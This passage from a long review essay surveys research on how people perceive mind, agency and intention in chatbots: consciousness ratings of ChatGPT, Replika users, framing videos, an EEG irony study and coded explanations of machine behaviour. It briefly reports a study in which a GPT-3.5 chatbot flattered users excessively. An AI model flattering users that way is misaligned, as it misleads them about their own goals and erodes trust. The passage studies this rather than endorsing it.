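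Consciousness ratings are also the wrong measure of agency. In the follow-up, people who thought ChatGPT more conscious also tended to credit it with feelings, but the link between ratings of consciousness and intelligence was much weaker. Participants gave an average rating of 59 to ten capacities grouped as intelligence, including planning, deciding, reasoning and memory, and 12 to ten emotions, from enjoyment to guilt. Chen and colleagues found almost the same averages. None of the ten intelligence questions was about wanting or intending. Hope and resentment come closer, but they were grouped with the emotions.

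Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT are more willing to take its advice. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, and it was right 62 per cent of the time, about as often as the participants were. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy did not improve.

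People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice much more often, while those who credited it with more capacity to feel took it slightly less often. Seeing more consciousness in ChatGPT had a small negative correlation with taking its advice (−0.10), and there was strong evidence against a positive correlation. Yet people who saw more consciousness in it said that they trusted its advice more in general.

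In this experiment, participants who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT relied on it more, though a chatbot that seems able to plan and decide might have aroused suspicion. Even a participant who suspected ChatGPT of having its own aims would have had little reason to reject its answer, because a chatbot has nothing to gain by misleading someone about the population of Colombia. The result might be different if the advice were about whether to keep paying for ChatGPT.

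### Users of companion chatbots

Companion chatbots such as Replika present themselves as friends or partners, and their users often talk to them for months. If conversation alone raised perceived agency, these users should give especially high ratings. *Chatbots as social companions* (Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, 2023) compared companion users with people who did not use companion chatbots. It reports each group's average ratings of a companion chatbot on seven-point scales.

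| | Companion users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3.61 | 3.91 |
| Experience | 3.60 | 1.96 |
| Consciousness | 4.00 | 3.01 |
| Human likeness | 4.33 | 2.99 |

Users gave much higher ratings than non-users for everything except agency, which they rated slightly lower, though that difference was not statistically significant. Jacobs found a similar division in *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 thesis covering eleven experiments. Loneliness predicted higher ratings of a language model's capacity to feel, depending on how much prior contact people had with such models, but it did not predict higher ratings of agency.

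So a short demonstration mainly raises ratings of agency, while companion users differ from other people mainly in their ratings of experience. Perhaps anyone can see within minutes that a chatbot is capable, whereas attributing feelings to it depends more on having or wanting a relationship with it. This is a guess, because no single study has compared the two kinds of contact using the same questions.

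*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Replika's users rated its perceived mind at 5.74 on average, and ChatGPT's users rated theirs at 3.81, a difference of more than one standard deviation. We would expect the opposite order if the ratings simply followed demonstrated ability, because ChatGPT is marketed as an assistant for practical tasks and Replika as a companion. One of the perceived-mind questions was whether the chatbot can plan for the future, but all the answers were combined into one score, so the gap may come more from answers about feeling than from answers about planning.

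The Replika and ChatGPT groups did not differ significantly on moral agency, for example on whether the chatbot has a sense of right and wrong (5.04 for Replika and 4.77 for ChatGPT). But Replika scored higher on a set of questions about understanding other minds, including whether the chatbot understands that lies can mislead people. Someone can agree that a chatbot understands this without thinking it would lie.

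### Why users' ratings do not show what use does

Several of these studies link use with higher ratings. Frequent users of ChatGPT were more likely to call it conscious, and participants in the exposure experiments who had more previous contact with chatbots attributed more mind to them overall. This pattern could arise because using a chatbot gradually makes people see a mind in it, but it can also arise when use has no effect on the ratings.

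A survey can find that frequent users rate a chatbot's agency higher than other people do, even if using chatbots changes nobody's opinion. For example, in a group of 100 people, 50 might always rate a chatbot's agency at 60 and the other 50 always at 20. If people who think more of chatbots are also keener to use them, 40 of the first group might become frequent users but only 10 of the second. The frequent users' average rating would then be 52 and everyone else's 28, a gap of 24 points.

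People who quit early add to the problem, because someone who finds a companion app mechanical and deletes it after two days will not appear in a survey of users with at least a month's experience. A third factor may also lead people both to use a chatbot and to see a mind in it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) provides evidence for one candidate, the desire for company.

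One study randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 people finished. On the first day, before learning which task they would get, participants rated how much they wanted company, support and someone to talk to. On days 7, 14 and 21, they answered 22 questions about the agency, experience, consciousness and human likeness of the chatbot or games they had been using. Among the 78 people who finished the study with Replika, those who had wanted more company at the start tended to see more human qualities in it later (a correlation of 0.40). Among the word-game players, the correlation was 0.07.

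These participants did not choose Replika, so their desire for company could not affect whether they used it, but it was still related to what they saw in the chatbot. Outside the experiment, this desire probably affects both whether people use a chatbot and what they see in it. In earlier work by Guingrich and Graziano, people who had sought out companion chatbots mentioned a wish for social connection as a reason. Loneliness, measured by a separate questionnaire, had almost no correlation with later ratings of Replika (0.03). The 22 questions produced a single score, which could hide a link between loneliness and experience alone, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the thesis by Jacobs.

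Guingrich and Graziano also looked for first-day answers that predicted the later ratings. People who already believed that AI had agency later saw more human qualities in Replika. With 29 possible predictors and 78 people, any single result could be due to chance, but this one held up under two methods of selecting predictors. It suggests that people's earlier beliefs about AI partly determine what they see in a new chatbot.

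The Replika users surveyed by Manoli and colleagues may have differed from the ChatGPT users in the same way. They were more inclined to see human qualities in technology generally, and more likely to agree, for example, that artificial beings contain a spirit. They may have chosen Replika because they already thought like this. But the survey measured everything at once, so months of using Replika may also have changed their view of machines.

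More experience with AI does not always go with higher ratings. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* found that participants with less experience of AI held an AI more responsible for what happened. Responsibility is a different judgment from perceived agency, so this result does not directly contradict the others. Between the surveys of 2023 and 2024, the share of Americans who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible score for consciousness rose from 33 to 43 per cent, although we might have expected growing familiarity to reduce it. The two surveys sampled different people, and only the second included the quiz about populations. The quiz is unlikely to explain the change, because participants who took it before rating ChatGPT gave slightly higher consciousness scores.

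To find out how using a chatbot changes people's ratings of it, researchers would have to assign people at random to use a chatbot or not, then have both groups rate the same chatbot. The 21-day experiment assigned people at random, but those who played word games rated the games instead of a chatbot. Some of them saw human qualities in a crossword or Wordle, perhaps because they thought of the game as an opponent.

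## Describing language models as machines, tools or companions

People hear chatbots described in advertisements and news reports, often before they have used one much. The makers of Replika have advertised companions "who care", while other companies sell similar technology as a way to do office work faster. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions like these change which mental capacities people attribute to language models. Participants rated reasoning and intention separately, so we can see how far people attribute one without the other.

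### Three short videos

In November 2024 the team recruited 470 American adults who knew little about AI and had no background in computer science. Of these, 94 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, and 47 per cent had used ChatGPT a few times but not regularly. The team randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos or no video, which made four groups of 116 to 119 people.

Each video lasted less than five minutes and corresponded to one of Dennett's three stances. In the machine video (the physical stance), the narrator explained that a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. In the tool video (the design stance), the narrator listed uses such as summarising text and advised viewers on how to word requests. In the companion video (the intentional stance), the narrator compared talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about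 you". All three videos had the same narrator and a similar passage on how models learn from text. The model appeared on screen as a labelled box in the machine and tool videos and as a robot in the companion video.

Participants then rated language models on 40 capacities, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). The instructions asked people who had seen a video to use both their previous experience and what they had just learned. People who had just heard language models described as "social and intelligent beings" may therefore have given higher ratings partly because they thought the instructions asked them to.

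### What the companion video changed

The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups together. These averages give equal weight to three sets of capacities, and almost everyone rated one set, the bodily capacities, close to 1. The plain average of all 40 ratings is higher, at about 3.3 after the companion video and 2.8 without a video, according to figures in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, a 2025 conference paper by Chen, Kim and colleagues on the same experiment.

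Some of this rise could be participants repeating what they had heard, because the companion narrator had credited language models with several of the capacities on the list. The team identified five: knowing things, having intelligence, communicating, having a personality and understanding how others feel. For these five, the companion group's average was about one point higher than that of the group without a video (5.12 and 4.13). For the other 35, it was 0.39 points higher (3.05 and 2.66). The companion video therefore also raised ratings of capacities the narrator had not attributed to language models, but by much less.

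Intentions were not among the five, although the script came close to mentioning them. The friend in the narrator's comparison "wants to know you even better", and the narrator also said that an AI companion can have its own preferences. Participants who gave higher ratings for having intentions may have made only a small inference from these lines. Higher ratings for capacities that the script did not mention or hint at are better evidence of a general change of view.

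Ratings of bodily capacities barely differed, however, averaging 1.14 in the companion group and 1.12 in the others. People who accepted that a language model might be like a caring friend still did not think it could feel bodily states such as hunger.

### Why the other videos did not lower the ratings

Neither the explanation of next-word prediction nor the tool video made a clear difference to how much of a mind people saw in a language model. In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues sorted the 40 capacities into the body, heart and mind groups from earlier research by Weisman and colleagues, and reported the averages for each group.

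| | No video | Machine | Tool | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind (13 capacities) | 4.58 | 4.54 | 4.55 | 5.05 |
| Heart (12 capacities) | 2.48 | 2.40 | 2.58 | 3.05 |
| Body (15 capacities) | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 2.00 |

One possible reason is that some of the ratings had little room to fall. The body group of ratings, which in this analysis included having intentions, having desires and free will, averaged 1.63 among people who saw no video. The scale starts at 1, so that average could fall by at most 0.63. It was 0.17 lower among people who watched the machine video, with a margin of error of roughly 0.22 either way. The video may therefore have had no effect on these ratings, or it may have lowered them by as much as 0.4, most of the possible fall. We can't conclude from this that a mechanistic explanation leaves people's views about a model's intentions unchanged.

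A lack of room to fall does not explain why the machine video barely changed ratings for the mind group, which included remembering, knowing things and making choices. These ratings averaged 4.58 without a video and 4.54 after the machine video, but could have fallen by more than three points. With the same margin of error, a fall as large as the 0.47-point rise after the companion video is very unlikely.

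Inattention isn't a good explanation either, because the machine and tool videos changed other answers. Compared with people who saw no video, those who watched either one were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. Those who watched the machine video also felt more positive about language models in general.

Perhaps most participants already thought of language models as machines or tools. The machine and tool videos would then have given them details but no reason to change their ratings, whereas the companion video would have presented an unfamiliar view. This would explain why the machine and tool groups gave ratings similar to those of the group that watched no video.

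The scripts provide another possible explanation. The narrator of the machine video described how language models work but never said that they lack intentions or understanding. Some of the wording may even have suggested the opposite. The narrator said that the attention mechanism helps a model "pay attention" to clues in a sentence, and "paying attention" was one of the capacities that participants rated. Viewers could also accept that a model predicts words and still think that it must know a lot to predict them well. To find out how far ratings can fall, the team would have needed a fourth video that denied mental capacities as plainly as the companion video asserted them.

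### Reasoning without intention

The body, heart and mind groups came from research on animals, people, robots and objects, and they fit language models badly. Doing computations was in the same group as feeling embarrassed, and having intentions was in the same group as getting hungry. For their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues ran a factor analysis on their own participants' ratings and got different groups.

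The cognitive, emotional and bodily groups had averages of 4.60, 1.75 and 1.12. The emotional group included intentions and free will, along with feelings such as happiness.

These groups don't mean quite the same thing as the two dimensions Gray and colleagues found in 2007. That study compared 13 characters, so its factors reflected differences between the characters. Here everyone judged language models, so the factors reflect differences between participants. Participants who saw more intention in language models than others did also tended to see more capacity for happiness. How highly they rated a model's reasoning predicted both of these judgments less well.

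Participants apparently distinguished between abilities visible in a model's answers, such as solving a problem or recalling a fact, and mental states that a person might suppose lie behind those answers, such as believing a statement or intending to achieve something by making it.

This interpretation has one statistical weakness. Two sets of ratings can correlate very highly only if their distributions are similar. If ratings of reasoning spread across the whole scale while ratings of intention and happiness mostly sit at 1, intention can correlate better with happiness than with reasoning for that reason alone. The averages of the three groups differ, as this artefact would predict. A better test is whether ratings of reasoning and intention change independently, and they did in the team's second study.

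The 2026 paper shows the average rating for having intentions only as a point on a chart. The closest printed figure is the average for five capacities (intentions, free will, thoughts, beliefs and self-awareness), which was 2.14 in November 2024. The average for intentions alone was probably a little higher, because participants who saw no video rated intentions above the other 14 capacities in the old body group, including thoughts and free will. The five cognitive capacities in the same comparison (reasoning, doing computations, knowing things, remembering and having intelligence) averaged 5.58.

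An average near the bottom of the scale can hide a minority with strong views. If 85 people out of 100 chose 1 and the other 15 chose 6, the average would be 1.75, the same as for the emotional group, and about one person in seven would be fairly sure that language models have intentions and feelings. The average would also be 1.75 if 25 people chose 1 and 75 chose 2, but then nobody would be fairly sure, and most people would be reluctant to rule it out completely.

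Participants also seem to have rated working toward a goal above having intentions. Among those who saw no video, working toward a goal ranked sixth of the 13 capacities in the old mind group, which averaged 4.58. Having intentions ranked first of the 15 in the old body group, but that group averaged only 1.63. The two ratings are consistent, because a model that writes a polite letter to a landlord can work toward the user's goal without wanting anything itself.

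A single agency score can't represent such a person well. The problem is worse when researchers want to measure a change in perceived agency. Suppose that people's agency ratings rise after they read clever answers from a chatbot. If the rating questions were mostly about thinking and planning, the readers may have concluded only that the chatbot solves problems better than they had assumed, without becoming more inclined to think that it acts intentionally. The same could be true of the exposure experiments by Jacobs and colleagues.

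Intelligence seems to contribute less than other capacities to whether people think of a language model as human-like. Chen and colleagues compared participants' ratings with their answers to a direct question about human-likeness, and found a correlation of 0.36 for the mind group of capacities and 0.49 for both the heart and body groups. People can evidently find a system clever without finding it much like a person, although the two judgments are somewhat correlated.

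People's judgments of reasoning and intention are not completely independent. People who watched the companion video rated language models 0.53 points higher on both cognitive and emotional capacities than people in the other groups did. Describing the models as caring friends therefore raised people's opinion of the models' intellect as well as their inner life, even though people can separate the two when nobody encourages them to make a connection.

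### More trust in a tool than in a companion

Participants in the first study also rated how far they agreed that they trusted the results from language models. The companion group, which saw more mental capacity in the models than the tool group did, averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for the tool group. The other groups' averages fell in between.

This may simply reflect what the narrators said. The tool narrator gave advice on getting better answers and ended by saying that people should learn to use language models "to obtain reliable information", which drew participants' attention to reliability. The companion narrator ended by saying that people need to know "when we can trust them", which reminded participants that trust might be misplaced. People might also be more careful with a friend, who can have motives, than with a tool, but nobody asked the participants about motives.

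The group that saw no video fell between the tool and companion groups in trust, so it is also unclear whether the tool video raised trust, the companion video lowered it, or both. The result does show that a description can lead people to attribute more mental capacities to a language model without increasing their trust in its answers.

### Contradictory answers in the second study

In August 2025 the team repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first. Before answering each one, they read a response of about 100 words from Theta, a fictitious language model. The researchers had prepared these responses with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the responses gave the right answer, and half contained a contradiction.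 In one contradictory response, Theta said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the Jamaican government had banned all diving there.

Participants also rated the five cognitive capacities and the five capacities that included intentions. Half of them gave these ratings before the questions and half afterwards. The effect of the companion video was about the same size as nine months earlier, so it was not peculiar to the first sample.

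The average rating for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while the average for intentions, free will, thoughts, beliefs and self-awareness barely changed (2.14 to 2.19). The second average also had room to fall by 0.36. This is fairly good evidence that people's opinion of what language models can do is separate from their opinion about whether the models have minds.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have changed their minds as they became more familiar with the technology. That is possible, but the researchers also changed how they chose participants. In 2024 they excluded people who said they knew a lot about AI, while in 2025 they instead excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week. People who rarely use chatbots after almost three years of access may well have a lower opinion of chatbots' abilities than the average person. The length of the questionnaire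 changed too. Reasoning may seem like more of a strength of language models in a list that includes hunger and tiredness than in a list of ten mostly intellectual capacities. Either change could have caused a fall as small as 0.36 points.

Working with Theta may also have lowered people's opinion of language models. In the companion group, those who rated the cognitive capacities after the questions gave an average rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them first. The tool group showed a similar difference (4.79 and 5.33). The evidence is weak, because there was no clear effect across all participants and the team had not specified this analysis in detail beforehand. The effect is at least plausible, since half of Theta's responses contradicted themselves.

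The videos had little influence on how much people relied on Theta overall. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, and the averages for the four groups were all between 74 and 77 per cent. Contradictions made a large difference, lowering agreement from 85 per cent when Theta's response was consistent to 62 per cent when it wasn't.

The machine group reacted more strongly to the contradictions than the other groups did. Its agreement with Theta fell from 87 per cent for consistent responses to 57 per cent for inconsistent ones. Theta was right exactly half the time, so someone who ignored it would still agree with it on about half of the questions. After a contradiction, people who had learned about next-word prediction therefore agreed with Theta only slightly more often than if they had not read its answer.

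The machine video may have had this effect because it explains how the contradiction could arise. If a model adds one likely word after another, it can easily produce two sentences that contradict each other, and neither deserves much confidence. Someone who thinks of Theta as a knowledgeable assistant might instead treat the contradiction as a slip and accept the stated answer. This is a guess, since the study did not ask participants how they explained the contradictions. The tool narrator also mentioned that language models have a random element, but that apparently wasn't enough to make people more careful.

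This extra caution is usually desirable, but it did not help in the experiment because the inconsistent responses gave the right answer as often as the consistent ones. Participants were right about 45 per cent of the time with both kinds of response. They did worse than chance because many of the questions have surprising answers. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign that something is wrong, so the machine video might help people make fewer mistakes.

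The machine video therefore affected behaviour without clearly affecting ratings of mental capacities. A researcher who collected only the ratings would have concluded that a mechanistic explanation makes no difference to how people treat a language model.

Even so, participants who rated the cognitive capacities higher relied on Theta more. The estimated chance that they agreed with Theta rose by about three percentage points with each additional point in their average rating. Ratings of the group of capacities that included intentions had no clear relationship with agreement. In Colombatto and colleagues' quiz about populations, people who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT also took its advice more often. Neither study shows that believing in a model's competence caused people to rely on it, since people who are generally impressed by computers might do more of both.

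### News stories that made no difference

Stone had 529 participants read news stories that described language models with either anthropomorphic or computational metaphors. The type of metaphor had no effect on the mental capacities people saw in ChatGPT. This seems at first to contradict the results of the video experiments.

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The companion video raised the average rating by a little more than half a standard deviation. If Stone divided the participants evenly between two kinds of story, the survey would almost certainly have detected an effect that large, but it would have had more than a one in three chance of missing an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. The stories may therefore have had a small effect, but probably not one nearly as large as the video's.

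The two studies asked people to respond to different things, and a newspaper's choice of metaphor is unlikely to influence people as much as the companion video did. A reader who sees in a newspaper that a chatbot "thinks" or "learns" can take this as a figure of speech. The companion video's narrator claimed directly that language models show empathy, understand people and are social beings. Participants had to stay on the page for the whole video, write down something they had learned from it and use it in their ratings.

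The participants may also have differed in how settled their opinions were. Stone asked about ChatGPT, which most people had heard a lot about by 2025. Chen and colleagues asked about language models in general and deliberately recruited people who knew little about AI. A single news story has less effect on an opinion formed over two or three years of hearing about a product.

Both findings can therefore be correct. A sustained, explicit claim that language models are like caring friends raises the ratings, at least for the next few minutes, while a few human metaphors in a news story do little or nothing. Neither study followed participants for longer, so we don't know whether the companion video's effect lasted until the next day, or whether years of human metaphors in the news have a cumulative effect that a single story doesn't. An experiment could separate the strength of the claim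 from the format by presenting the companion script as a newspaper article and asking half the readers about ChatGPT and half about language models in general.

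## Whether people read intentions into what a chatbot says

People gave language models low ratings for intentions and related capacities when Chen and colleagues asked them directly. But they may react differently to a particular remark, because following a conversation usually involves working out what the other party means. Researchers have tested this with brain recordings and with explanations that people choose or write.

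### Irony from an AI companion

Irony is a useful test of whether people attribute intentions to a chatbot, because taking a remark as ironic requires assuming that the speaker meant something other than what they literally said. Suppose a woman says she ate fried chicken all day, and a friend replies, "You ate so healthily!" The reply is ironic if the friend heard her correctly, but a mistake if he thought she said "salad".

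For *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025, revised 2026) prepared 80 replies like this one in Chinese. Each reply was ironic after one statement (here, about fried chicken) and literally true after another (about salad). The 59 participants were native Mandarin speakers with an average age of 23. The researchers had scripted all the replies, but they told 30 participants that the replies came from a person and 29 that they came from an AI companion developed in the laboratory. Each participant read 40 ironic dialogues, 40 literal ones and 80 neutral ones.

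Participants later reread the ironic and literal dialogues and chose a reason whenever they thought a reply didn't literally fit the statement before it. The percentages below are shares of all the ironic dialogues each group read.

| | Human source | AI source |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 (70%) | 634 (55%) |
| Misunderstanding | 177 (15%) | 455 (39%) |
| Politeness | 102 (9%) | 40 (3%) |

Irony was the most common choice for both sources, but participants were much more likely to think that the AI had misunderstood. Once they had decided that a reply was ironic, the source made no clear difference to whether they considered it humorous or sarcastic.

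Rao and colleagues describe this as a "partial" intentional stance. If people had taken the full stance towards the AI, the two columns would look the same. If they had not taken it at all, misunderstanding would be the most common choice for the AI. The result was in between. "Partial" describes the group average and may not describe any single participant. An average of 55 per cent could mean that everyone heard irony in about half of the AI's replies, or that 16 of the 29 participants always heard it and the other 13 never did.

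The choice of "misunderstanding" is also hard to interpret, because a person who misunderstands still has beliefs and intentions. Rao and colleagues connect this answer with mechanistic explanation, since the participant is treating the reply as an error and not as a deliberate act. But someone who thinks "it believed she had eaten salad and meant to praise her" is explaining the reply by a belief and an intention, which is what Dennett meant by the intentional stance. Participants who chose this answer doubted that the AI intended irony, but they may still have thought that it intended a compliment. The researchers could have distinguished them from participants who saw no intention at all by adding an option such as "the program produced a stock phrase".

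Some of the difference between the groups may come from the procedure. The AI group rated AI on scales such as "artificial" to "genuine" before reading the dialogues, while the other group did so afterwards. The early questions may have made the AI group more sceptical. Rao and colleagues also suggest that some scripted replies may have sounded unnatural, and that participants were more willing to blame this on an AI's misunderstanding than on a person's.

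According to Rao and colleagues, an older experiment by Utsumi, Watanabe and Wakayama had a different result: people rated irony from an early computer system as about as ironic and intentional as irony from a person. Rao and colleagues suggest that people responded to simple machines out of social habit, whereas a language model makes them think about whether it has intentions. But they acknowledge that the experiments also differed in language, design and type of irony.

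### What the brain recordings add

Participants read the replies one word at a time while Rao and colleagues recorded their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small voltages at the scalp. The researchers compared the average voltage after ironic and literal uses of the key word, such as "healthily". EEG researchers name waves by their direction and approximate timing, so the P600 is a positive wave about 600 milliseconds after the word.

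Irony increased the P200, which researchers associate with noticing that a word doesn't fit, by 0.50 microvolts when the source was human and 0.21 when it was an AI. It increased the P600, which they associate with reinterpreting a remark, by 0.62 microvolts for the human and 0.35 for the AI. The P300, a wave between the two, increased by similar amounts in both groups. This increase may just reflect surprise, since irony was fairly rare in the experiment. Rao and colleagues conclude that people put less effort into working out what the AI meant.

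EEG has the advantage of recording a response before participants have to explain anything, but researchers can't tell from a voltage what someone believes. A smaller P600 could mean that participants thought the AI had no intentions, or that they expected it to make less sense and so didn't try as hard to understand it. In an earlier experiment by the same team, grammatical errors produced a larger P600 when people thought a language model had written them, possibly because they expected its grammar to be better than a person's. The P600 therefore depends on both expectations about the text and judgments about intention.

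Another result makes the P600 even harder to interpret. In the AI group, participants who considered AI more sincere or trustworthy showed a smaller increase in the P600, which Rao and colleagues take to mean that these participants found the irony easier to understand. So a smaller P600 is taken to mean less attribution of intention when we compare the two groups, but easier understanding when we compare people within the AI group. Both interpretations could be right, but we can't tell from the wave alone which one applies.

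The smaller average may also partly reflect that the AI group took fewer replies as irony. The analysis included replies that participants later called misunderstandings. If only replies taken as irony increased the P600, and did so equally for both sources, the AI group's average increase would be about 0.49 microvolts instead of 0.62. This would account for about half of the observed difference.

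The statistics probably make the difference in the recordings look more certain than it is. The analysis used more than 260,000 readings from 62 electrodes, but from only 59 people. The statistical model allowed for differences in people's overall voltage, but not in how strongly each person responds to irony. If a few people in one group happened to respond unusually strongly, this could look like an effect of the source. The participants' choices are therefore better evidence than the recordings are that people hear less irony in an AI's remarks.

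### Choosing between a motive and a mechanism

Before language models became common, researchers asked similar questions about robots. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each story had a slider between two explanations, one referring to a mental state, such as curiosity, and the other to a mechanism, such as calibration. A score of 0 meant a fully mechanistic explanation and 100 a fully mentalistic one.

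The average score was 40.73, slightly on the mechanistic side, but averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between stories with and without people, but they tested which stories people answered in similar ways, not which scored higher. In the published averages, the 11 stories with one human averaged 54, and the 21 in which the robot was alone averaged 35. However, the two stories with two humans averaged only 29, and the stories differed in other ways too, so a human's presence may not explain the gap. If it does, people should be quite willing to explain a chatbot's behaviour by mental states, since a chatbot is normally talking to someone.

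A slider makes answers easy to compare, but people can't move it towards one explanation without moving it away from the other. Someone might put it in the middle because they think that a robot looked at a ball out of curiosity and that its curiosity is the result of programming, or because they have no idea. Participants also choose between sentences that they might never have thought of themselves. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a new version of the test, but participants still judge prepared descriptions.

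### Coding people's own explanations

Researchers can instead ask people why a machine did something and then sort their answers. De Graaf and Malle (2019) did this for robots in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, by Thellman and de Graaf, cites this work as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots' behaviour with the same concepts they use for human behaviour.

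The method distinguishes reasons from causes. A *reason* is a belief or desire that someone acts on, while a mere *cause* produces behaviour without the agent choosing it. Researchers also note whether a reason contains a *mental-state marker*, a word such as "thinks" or "wants".

Imagine that a chatbot gives two users a library's normal Monday opening hours, although the library is closed that Monday for a public holiday. One user explains, "It thought I meant an ordinary Monday, and it wanted to give me a quick answer." The other says, "Its training data mostly had the normal hours, so that's what came out." A researcher could code their explanations like this:

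| Part of the explanation | Code | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| It thought I meant an ordinary Monday | Reason (belief) | "thought" |
| It wanted to give me a quick answer | Reason (desire) | "wanted" |
| Its training data mostly had the normal hours | Cause | None |

These cases are easy to classify, but "It gave those hours because the library usually opens on Mondays" is harder. If a user said this about a librarian, we would take it as the librarian's reason, even without the word "thought". If they said it about a chatbot, it could equally be a remark about the training data. "It got confused" mentions a mental state, but as a cause, since nobody gets confused on purpose. A researcher who records only whether an explanation mentions a mental state might group it with "it wanted to give me a quick answer", although only the second explanation attributes a goal.

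Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, classified people's explanations of a chatbot's statement by whether they mentioned a mental state. The 137 Korean participants first discussed a stressful experience with Allen, a scripted chatbot. They then read a cartoon in which Allen says it likes a present that wasn't the one it wanted, and they wrote down why it said so. Of their explanations, 83 mentioned a mental state, such as not wanting to hurt the giver's feelings, and 54 did not, including some that referred to an algorithm. Yet the same participants gave Allen an average rating of only 2.9 out of 7 for its ability to think, act by itself and feel pain or fear.

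The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the cartoon's premise was that Allen had wanted a different present. Participants who explained the reply by Allen's wishes may only have been continuing the story. Participants also answered the questions about thinking and feeling first, which may have prompted them to think about mental states. The rating combined agency with pain and fear, so it would be low for anyone who thought Allen could plan but not feel.

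Few if any studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to have coded users' own explanations of a language model's behaviour in this way. In a 2026 experiment that Vonasch co-authored, participants explained why a robot or a person would offer them a parking spot and, in one version, ten dollars to take it, but they only read about the robot in a story.

In *Flexibility in Chatbot Identity Perception*, Göldi (2024) had 145 people discuss their personal goals with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and flattered them excessively. He reminded one group that the chatbot was a machine, another that it came across as a person, and a third that they could choose how to see it. When participants described the chatbot afterwards, the first group focused on technical explanations for its behaviour, while the second noticed human-like qualities but criticised the flattery as disingenuous. Göldi summarises these comments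 without counting them, so we can't tell how large the difference was. If it is real, some users saw the flattery as a feature of the program and others saw it as insincere.

### Automatic reactions and considered opinions

Lee and Hahn call the ratings *explicit* mind perception and the written explanations *implicit*. They define explicit processes as controlled and conscious, and implicit ones as automatic and outside awareness. By that definition, "implicit" doesn't fit the written explanations very well, because someone who writes that Allen didn't want to hurt anyone's feelings has had time to think and knows what she has written. The question is indirect, since it is about Allen's behaviour rather than its mind, but the answer needn't be automatic.

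People often treat computers socially while saying that they are only machines. In a 1999 experiment, Nass, Moon and Carney had people use a computer and then evaluate its performance. Participants gave higher ratings when they answered on the same computer than when they answered on a different computer or on paper, as if they were being polite.

Rao and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study by Wei and colleagues in which participants' ratings did not distinguish a chatbot from a person, but a computer program could still identify which one a participant had been dealing with from activity in brain regions associated with thinking about other minds. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* reviews earlier research in which such regions responded to human partners but not to a robot or a computer program.

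Implicit measures do not consistently show that people believe in a chatbot's mind more than they say they do. Participants were more polite to a computer than their stated opinions would suggest, but brain responses differed between a chatbot and a person even when ratings did not. In the irony experiment, both choices and brain responses suggested that participants attributed less intention to the AI. But Rao and colleagues did not ask participants how far they thought the AI *could* have intentions, so we can't compare either measure with their stated beliefs.

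### Whether intentional talk is only a convenient way of speaking

Participants called more than half of the AI's ironic replies ironic, although other people give language models low ratings for having intentions. One explanation is that people talk about a chatbot's intentions the way Dennett's electrician talked about what lightning wants. A user who says a chatbot "was joking" may only be describing the kind of text it produced.

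Whether people believe a chatbot's intentions are real may make little practical difference. Datteri (2025) reports that Thellman and Ziemke know of no evidence that people's beliefs about whether a robot's mental states are real affect how well they can predict its behaviour. Two people who expect a chatbot to apologise because it "wants to please" will make the same prediction, even if only one of them thinks the wish is real.

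Datteri replies that it is unclear how anyone could attribute a mental state without being committed to some view about whether it exists. On his account, the attribution consists in beliefs, and words are only fallible evidence of them. People who say that a chatbot "wants to please" may have quite different beliefs:

- A *realist* thinks that it really has this wish.
- A *reductionist* thinks that the sentence is true because of something non-mental, for example because the company rewarded agreeable answers during training.
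- A *fictionalist* thinks that it is true only within a story, as it is true that Hamlet wants revenge.

Someone might also assume the wish exists, without believing it does, just to predict the chatbot's next reply. Datteri calls this *instrumentalism* and treats it as a decision rather than a belief.

Datteri's distinctions are useful even if we use "attribute" more loosely than he does. Slider ratings and coded explanations don't distinguish the people he calls realists from those he calls fictionalists. To tell them apart, researchers could ask participants to restate their explanations as literally as they can, or ask whether the chatbot would still have had the wish if nobody had been talking to it.

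Some evidence suggests that mental-state explanations are more than a figure of speech. When Allen expressed empathy, participants who explained its behaviour by mental states rated its messages at 4.5 out of 7 for effectiveness, and the others rated them at 3.2. When Allen only asked questions, the two groups gave almost the same ratings (4.5 and 4.6). If the explanations were just a way of speaking, it is not obvious why they would be related to how people respond to sympathy. However, participants wrote their explanations after the conversation, so those who liked Allen's sympathy may have described Allen more generously.

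### The model, the character or neither

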